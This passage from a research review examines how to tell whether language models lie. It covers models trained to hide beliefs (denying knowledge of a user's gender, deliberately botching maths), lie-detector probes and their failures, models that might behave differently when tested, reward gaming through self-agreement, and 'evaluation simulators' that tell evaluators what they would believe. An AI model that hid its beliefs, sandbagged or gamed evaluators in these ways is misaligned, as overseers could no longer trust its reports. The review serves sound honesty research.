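| 5 of 5 agree | 12% | 77% |
| 10 of 10 agree | 1.3% | 60% |
| At least 18 of 20 agree | 1.2% | 92% |

Requiring 18 of 20 is better than 10 of 10 because it allows an occasional stray answer, but it takes twice as many replies. Either rule would lower the published lie rates by moving some lies into the "no belief" category. Weaker models would probably lose more cases this way, so evaluators comparing models should divide the number of lies by the number of cases with a settled belief.

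No threshold eliminates false positives, since the second model still departs from its usual answer 5% of the time. An evaluator can measure the false positive rate by asking the neutral question once more and scoring the reply as if the model had given it under pressure. The share of these replies that contradict the usual answer is the lie rate to expect if pressure has no effect, so only the excess over that rate is evidence of lying.

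A strict rule also discards some clear cases. The birth-year model has no settled belief, so its claim of 1968 would usually not count as a lie, although it contradicts all 20 neutral replies. The evaluator could instead calculate the pressured statement's sampled confidence under the neutral prompt, which is 0 for 1968 and 0.25 for 1962. Allowing for sampling error, a result of 0 is still good evidence that the pressure produced the statement, even if nobody can say which year the model believes.

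### Verifying the beliefs of models trained to lie

Lie detectors are programs designed to detect lying from a model's reasoning, activations or token probabilities. Testing them requires examples that are known to be lies. To get them, researchers often train a model to say false things. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim or learned the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to contradict.

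They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One kind of model treats the user as female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine forms. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does, but replies that it has no such information. Another kind deliberately makes mistakes on mathematics questions in English.

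Cooney and colleagues verified the beliefs in two ways. They discarded every reply in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But they had trained the models on examples of this reasoning, which the models might repeat without using, so they also gave some of the models new kinds of task in which the belief was relevant but not mentioned. Among the models with a secret about gender, Qwen 3.5 relied on the secret in 60% of these tasks and Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. Even a model with a firm belief might score below 100%, because it could answer many of the questions without using the belief.

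This is stronger evidence than a consistent answer to a direct question, but the new tasks covered only three of the seven behaviours. For the other four, which include inventing academic citations and self-promotion, the only evidence is the written reasoning.

The table shows the balanced accuracy of four lie detectors. This is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies classified as honest, so random guessing scores 0.5. The prompted lies came from models instructed or encouraged to lie about trivia questions that they answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

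| Detector | What it examines | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | The written reasoning and the reply | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge did best on the trained lies, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that a reader could recognise from the reasoning, which the judge reads. The Apollo probe did better than its 0.52 suggests. It tended to give the trained lies higher scores than honest replies (its AUROC was 0.75), but the cut-off for calling something a lie was badly placed. Cooney and colleagues had set it so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary replies. They conclude that current detectors can't support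 high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Self-reports can also be unreliable evidence of what a model believes. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many earlier test models, confessed to hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while the two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A confession from Llama is therefore weak evidence that it has the behaviour, or knows that it does.

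### Default belief and role-play

Role-play makes it harder to decide whether a model is lying. If a system prompt tells a model to be a conspiracy theorist and it denies the Moon landing, it might be lying, or it might be sincerely speaking for the character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's default belief as what it consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant with no reason to lie. The paper counts any reply that contradicts this belief as a lie, whatever character the model is playing, because a false answer can mislead a user regardless of why the model gave it.

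They establish the model's default belief by drawing five answers at temperature 1 under the ordinary assistant prompt. Five is a small sample, but that matters less here because the questions are about basic facts, such as whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Half came from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 characters, including a medieval physician and a flat-earther. They tested nine earlier versions of probes, including the Did-You-Lie probe, and most had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama's replies. But every true reply followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the prompt. When the researchers placed both true and false replies after the character prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC fell from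 0.90 to 0.33, well below chance.

Some probes seem to have learned to detect disobedience instead of lying. In one test, von Klinski and colleagues asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the reply "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. With one exception, the earlier probes did worse than chance. The researchers trained a new probe partly on examples where the instructions require a wrong answer. It scored 0.98 in both character tests and perfectly on the bracket test, but its training was designed to prevent the kind of mistake the bracket test checks for.

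Von Klinski and colleagues drop every question that the assistant gets wrong, because they want to test knowledge the model clearly has. This makes the labels more reliable, but the data can't be used to study sincere error. Every default belief in the data is true, so a detector that had learned to recognise well-known falsehoods would score as well as one that tracked the model's own belief. To tell the two detectors apart, one would need questions that the model consistently gets wrong, such as the birth-year question. There, a lie detector should accept 1961 from a model that always believes it, and flag 1962 if pressure makes the same model say that.

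### Asking a model to re-score its answer

An evaluator can also show the model its own answer in a fresh context and ask how likely the answer is to be true. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confidently Deceptive* with Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. When each model first answered, they asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be correct, which they call belief, and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, which they call commitment. The fresh context contained the question and the answer, but not the earlier ratings or the instruction that had produced the answer.

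The questions included 334 from MASK. A separate monitor model read the reasoning and the reply, compared them with the correct answer, and decided whether the reply was deceptive. When the instructions only asked the tested model to reason its way to an answer, the monitor flagged 27% of Qwen's replies to the MASK questions, 22% of GLM's and 8% of GPT-OSS's. These figures cannot be compared with the 2025 lie rates, because the monitor did not compare the replies with neutral answers from the same model.

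With the same plain instructions, Qwen's and GLM's re-scored belief in their deceptive answers averaged 0.16 to 0.56, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers. When the instructions were to give a false answer, re-scored belief was lower still, at 0.05 to 0.27 in the reported comparisons. Low belief therefore didn't depend on the original instruction being present. In MASK, however, the pressure often comes from the question itself, so a context that repeats the question may not be fully neutral.

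The difference between the groups may also reflect ordinary error. The monitor rarely flags a correct answer, so the deceptive replies are mostly false and many of the others are true. A model that can tell right answers from wrong ones would produce the same pattern without any lying. Comparing deceptive answers with honest mistakes would better test whether low belief is a sign of deception.

Commitment was a poor guide to belief. Asad and colleagues told Qwen to answer one set of ethical dilemmas falsely and express maximum certainty. Its deceptive replies had an average commitment of 0.85 but an average belief of only 0.05. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive replies to the same prompt, people said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

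Re-scoring takes one call, while resampling takes many. Re-scoring can also assess a long or unusual statement that would never recur in a sample. But it shows the model the answer, and models often accept whichever answer they see, so the birth-year model might rate 1958 well above the 0.10 share that year has in its neutral replies. Resampling avoids this problem by making the model produce the year itself, and also shows what the model would have said instead. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the re-scored number doesn't verify an internal belief.

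The two checks can disagree. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. They asked for the belief ratings in the same reply, with the trigger still present. Versions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B rated their belief in the triggered false answers at an average of 0.84 and 0.87, respectively. Without the trigger, these models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly. If prompts without the trigger count as neutral, the false answers look like lies because they contradict the model's belief, but the ratings make them look like sincere errors. They may be neither if the training produced only an automatic response to the trigger.

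### When the neutral answers are misleading too

All of these comparisons assume that the model is honest when nobody is pressing it. If it also misleads under the neutral prompt, its resampled answers are recorded as its belief even though it doesn't believe them. Suppose a model has the information that the actor was born in 1962 but always says 1961. Its neutral answers would pass any consistency check, and it would count as honest if it also told the reporter 1961. If pressure led it to say 1962, the benchmark would count that correct answer as a lie.

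The models that Cooney and colleagues trained show how this could happen. If asked whether it knows the user's gender, the model that treats users as female would probably deny it in nearly every new context. More samples would only make the denial look more settled. Neutral changes to the context, such as the irrelevant sentences added in the tests, might not help either, because the model learned to deny the knowledge whenever the question comes up. The French translation reveals the knowledge because the model can use it there without admitting to it.

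Indirect questions reveal a model's belief only if the model hasn't learned to hide it in those answers too. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers must reveal a test model's belief in some other way before they can prove it is lying, so they can test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose. A capable model might also recognise the test and make its lies easier to detect there than in ordinary use. A detector could therefore score much better on verified lies than on lies that nobody has found a way to verify.

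## Training models to report their own answer distribution

Models describe the range of their own answers badly when simply prompted to, but well after they are shown 10 or 20 samples. Sampling that many answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to train models to report the range without sampling. They usually collect repeated answers to a few thousand questions, calculate how often each answer recurs, and train the model to express that share in a single reply. The labels come from the model's own answers, so this method doesn't need an answer key.

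### Hedges that fit the samples

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, drew ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. They compared each answer with the other nine and added a hedge that suited the share that didn't contradict it. The hedges follow a meta-analysis of how people interpret such phrases. Applied to the 20 birth-year replies, the procedure gives:

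| Answer | Other replies that agree | Training sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 12 of 19 (0.63) | "It is likely that he was born in 1961." |
| 1962 | 4 of 19 (0.21) | "It is unlikely that he was born in 1962." |
| 1958 | 1 of 19 (0.05) | "It is impossible that he was born in 1958." |

The training data includes every sampled answer, not just the most common one, so the model should learn to give each year as often as before but with a suitable hedge. This also solves the problem of choosing a hedge before giving the answer. The model can begin 65% of replies with "It is likely" and continue with 1961, and begin 25% with "It is unlikely" and continue with 1962.

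Some of the resulting sentences are strange. Someone who asks for a birth year and reads that 1958 is impossible might think the model has ruled that year out, when it has only guessed. After training, OLMo 2 13B, an open model, used "impossible" for 34% of its PopQA answers, though "I don't know" would often be clearer.

Training raised this model's cMFG on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78, while prompting it to hedge raised the score only to 0.58. Two smaller models reached 0.71 and 0.79 after training. These scores are close to the 0.75 that a speaker would get by calling every answer fifty-fifty, but the trained model used the whole range of hedges. A better comparison is a speaker who uses each hedge as often as the model does but attaches them to answers at random. The last column estimates that speaker's score from the published hedge frequencies, assuming each hedge means the midpoint of its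 range.

| Version of OLMo 2 13B | cMFG | Same hedges at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge inside the sentence | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Hedge in a separate sentence at the end | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| A number instead of words | 0.81 | 0.70 |

All three versions clearly beat the random speaker, so the confidence they express follows the samples to some extent. The numerical version has the highest score but not the largest gain, partly because it never gave a confidence above 0.80, and staying near the middle of the scale is a safe way to score well.

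The gains carried over to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where the version with hedges inside the sentence scored 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the kind of hedge.

### Predicting the spread as a number

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state the probability that its answer was wrong. They first sampled several answers to each question and converted them into vectors that represent their meaning. They then built a matrix of the similarities between every pair of vectors and calculated the entropy of its eigenvalues. In the birth-year example, if two answers had a similarity of 1 when they gave the same year and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues would be 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, and the entropy would be 0.86, the same as the semantic entropy. With real vectors,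 answers can also be partly similar.

An entropy of 0.86 isn't a probability, so Jenane and colleagues used questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts entropy into the chance of a wrong answer. Their target therefore depends on both the samples, which rank the questions by uncertainty, and the known answers, which determine the probabilities.

The model then practised by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. If u is the uncertainty it states and t is the target, the reward is

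$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\ |u - t|)$$

With a target t of 0.40, any stated value between 0.35 and 0.45 earns the maximum reward of 0.95, while a stated value of 0.10 earns 0.70. Scoring by absolute error doesn't encourage exaggeration here because t is a fixed number, not the outcome of a single fresh reply.

The table compares this training with training whose reward depends only on whether each answer was right. The trivia questions resembled the training data, but the school mathematics problems did not.

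| Training | Calibration error, trivia | AUROC, trivia | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| None, but reasons about its uncertainty | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Right or wrong answers | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Entropy of samples | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Training on entropy gave much better calibration but didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better. The entropy-trained version's statements had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the entropy-based targets. The version trained only on whether its answers were right reached 0.52 without ever seeing those targets, so learning to predict errors also taught it something about the spread of its answers. These results all come from one model with 7 billion parameters.

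### Correct answers as the target

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence q together. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating how likely that is. This depends on the penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

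On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, this reward produced a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a reward based on correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same, at 62% and 63%. On six other datasets, calibration error averaged 0.21 with this reward and 0.46 with the correctness reward.

The correct-answer target agrees with the sampled-answer target only if the model's answer shares are already calibrated, as these versions of the birth-year example show:

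| Model | Share of 1961 in its replies | How often such answers are right | Target from samples | Target from correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.65 | 0.65 | 65% | 65% |
| Overconfident | 1.00 | 0.60 | 100% | 60% |
| Underconfident | 0.65 | 0.90 | 65% | 90% |

For the overconfident model, "60% sure" is useful to someone who wants to know the year, but it doesn't show that the model would say 1961 every time. Training that rewards correct answers can create this mismatch, because the model gets the most reward by always giving the most likely answer. If 1961 has a 65% chance of being right, the ideal model answers 1961 every time and says it is 65% sure. Its sampled confidence is then 1, so its faithfulness is only 0.65.

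*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends this method to a list of answers, each with its own probability. The reward compares the list with the correct answer, not with the model's sampled answers. Suppose a model answers 1961 in 65% of samples, 1962 in 25% and 1958 in 10%, and the correct year is 1962. A list with these probabilities has an average squared error of (0.65² + 0.75² + 0.10²)/3 = 0.33. Changing the probabilities to 40% for 1961, 50% for 1962 and 10% for 1958 reduces the error to 0.14, even though the list no longer matches the samples.

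The method makes models produce more varied answers. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be acceptable, Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per question in one list of three, compared with 0.65 in three separate replies from a model trained to give single answers. It also used 63% fewer tokens. However, the first diagnosis on its list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer.

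It isn't always obvious whether a confidence label measures agreement or correctness. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, drew ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B and based the label on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the title, this label measures correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong year ten times gets 5% even though its answers all agree.

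Cacioli's planned experiment failed because it used only questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all the labels were therefore high, and the model learned to give 95% almost every time. When Cacioli included the other questions in an unplanned follow-up, the AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.55 to 0.77. But the model gave either 5% or 95% for almost every question, so it had learned to sort its answers into two groups rather than report a share.

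### Putting the samples in the prompt

A model can also use its answer distribution without any training. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) sample ten answers and put them into a second prompt. The prompt tells the model to answer if the samples agree, ask the user for clarification if they reflect different readings of the question, and decline to answer if they contradict each other on the facts. They call the method belief-augmented generation.

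The experiments tested six models on 1,832 real search questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. One question asked for the female singer on "Gimme Shelter", which could mean Merry Clayton, who sang on the record, or Lisa Fischer, who sang it on tour. With the best prompt for each model, accuracy rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points, and by 18.5 points when the model could sample again after the user had clarified the question. These figures exclude questions the model declined to answer. Most of the gain in the Qwen3 models came from avoiding errors by declining to answer, rather than from knowing more answers.

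When Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were shown samples of their own answers, they answered directly if the entropy of the samples was low, and asked or declined more often as it rose. When they were given the same instructions without the samples, their choices showed no such pattern. The samples evidently supplied information that the models hadn't used on their own.

The models had trouble telling ambiguity from ignorance. When their samples named different actors for one film role, they sometimes invented extra adaptations of the film to explain the disagreement, and asked which one the user meant. The method also needs ten extra replies for every question, but the samples always come from the current model, so they can't be out of date.

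### Labels that go out of date

Training changes the model, so labels computed from its earlier answers may no longer be accurate. Suppose a model is trained to call 1961 "likely" because 1961 made up a 0.65 share of its sampled answers. If training raises that share to 0.95, "likely" understates the model's confidence, even though the model learned the label perfectly. Yona and colleagues (2026) call this the bootstrapping paradox. Any later training, such as an update that adds new facts, can have the same effect.

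How much training changes the answers varies between studies. Eikema and colleagues compared 20 answers from before training with 20 from after it, and measured how much probability had moved between answers. The difference was close to what they found between two sets of answers from the unchanged model. But in Cacioli's follow-up, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so at least 7.5% of the answers must have changed, and the labels no longer fully matched the model.

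Jenane and colleagues avoid the problem by having the original model produce the answer, then switching on a small set of additional weights trained only to report uncertainty. The answers can't shift because the original model's weights don't change. But if a developer later updates that model, they will need new labels to retrain the reporting weights.

Another solution is to draw new samples throughout training so that the labels reflect the model's current answers, but this gives the model a new way to raise its score.

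### Raising the score without better self-knowledge

When the labels follow the model, it can improve the match between its words and its answers by changing either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, show this by splitting the training signal in two. Let y be what the model does in response to a prompt x, let m be its report in response to a question x′ about its behaviour, and let φ measure how well they match. The gradient of the loss is

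$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla \log p(y \mid x) + \nabla \log p(m \mid x')\big)\,\phi(m, y)\Big]$$

The first term changes the model's behaviour to fit its report, and the second changes the report to fit the behaviour. The first can be useful. When Pres and colleagues trained a model to follow its own stated safety rules, its failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. On factual questions, though, the first term can just make the model more likely to stick to its answers.

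Suppose the birth-year model never hedges. Each reply's faithfulness equals the share of its answer, so the average is

$$0.65^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.10^2 \approx 0.50$$

If training changes the shares to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the average rises to 0.82. The model's answers express the same confidence as before and its self-knowledge hasn't improved, but it gives the wrong year more often. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which rewarding a model for agreeing with itself drives it towards its initial majority answer. Raising the sampling temperature changes how quickly this happens but doesn't prevent it.

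An evaluator can detect this narrowing by resampling the model before and after training and comparing how often each answer appears, as Eikema and colleagues did. Scoring the new reports against a frozen copy of the original model also helps. If the reports match the current model better but the original worse, the model's answers have probably changed. Training only the report prevents the reward from acting on the answers directly, although reports and answers may still affect each other if the same weights produce both.

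A model can also learn a shortcut that has little to do with its own state. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question contains a rare name. Suppose that out of 100 questions about the birth years of obscure people, the model's answer has a share of 0.20 on 80 and 0.95 on the other 20. If it always expresses a confidence of 0.20, its average faithfulness is 0.85, but its stated confidence is far too low for the 20 people whose birth years it gives consistently.

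This shortcut would also work on other trivia datasets, so the transfer that Eikema and colleagues found doesn't rule it out. They report that where training reduced faithfulness, it did so most on questions with high sampled confidence, because the model now sounded less sure than it should. A rare-name rule would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary errors in learning.

Cacioli ran a control that shuffled the confidence labels between questions. The AUROC was 0.50, so the main experiment's success didn't come from learning a format. But shuffling also destroys any link between rare names and low confidence, so the control can't rule out that the model learned this link as a shortcut. A more direct test would use questions about equally obscure people, some with stable answers and some without, and check whether the model's hedging still differs between the two groups.

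Yona and colleagues list three other kinds of test:

- In concept injection, researchers alter the model's internal activations while leaving the question unchanged. If they could change its confidence in this way, its hedge should change too, whereas a rule based on names would give the same hedge.
- Cross-model tests, like the one that Zeng and colleagues ran, check whether a model predicts itself better than another model does. A rule about rare names would give it no such advantage, because the other model can learn the rule too.
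- Strategic games give the model a reason to act on its confidence, for example by answering a question itself or passing it to a partner.

Pres and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that training can produce real self-reports. They trained a model to generate flips for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. The model also learned to state the probability for 50 of the coins, but saw only flips for the other 50. For 40 of those other 50 coins, they then rewarded the model for statements that predicted its own flips.

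On the last ten coins, which they had left out of this reward, the R² between stated and actual frequencies rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. A coin's name presumably gives no clue to its bias, so a rule like the one for rare names would not help. But ten coins are a small sample, and reporting a recently learned frequency may be easier for the model than predicting its answer to a question about a birth year.

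### Why belief is harder to reward

Answer shares describe a model's behaviour, so developers can measure them by asking it the same question repeatedly. The model's beliefs, however, may differ from everything it says. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses what this means for training a model to be honest.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value the model considers most probable. Developers can't directly reward honesty because they can't observe what the model considers probable. They can reward answers they judge to be true, and for a sufficiently capable model with enough information, the honest answer will also be the true one. But a model that gives the answer the evaluator would believe earns the same reward. Friedl and colleagues call this model an evaluation simulator.

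They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs as well as possible is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. The second result assumes that the training method has no preference between models that perform equally well. Under this result, training could still produce an honest model but isn't guaranteed to. The result also doesn't rule out methods that use the model's internal activations as well as its behaviour.

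Training a model to report its answer shares avoids part of this problem, because the developers can observe the correct shares. But they rely on a judge to group or compare the answers, and the judge can be wrong. In the earlier example with eight replies of 1961 and eight refusals, a judge that ignored refusals gave 1961 a sampled confidence of 0.80. If the judge always made this mistake, a model trained on its labels would learn to say "80%", although it names 1961 in only 40% of its replies.

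The problem remains in full for beliefs that a model hides. If a model hides the actor's true birth year and always answers 1961, the recipe labels 1961 "certain" and trains the model to sound certain when it gives that answer. Developers can correct the label only if another task has already revealed the hidden belief.
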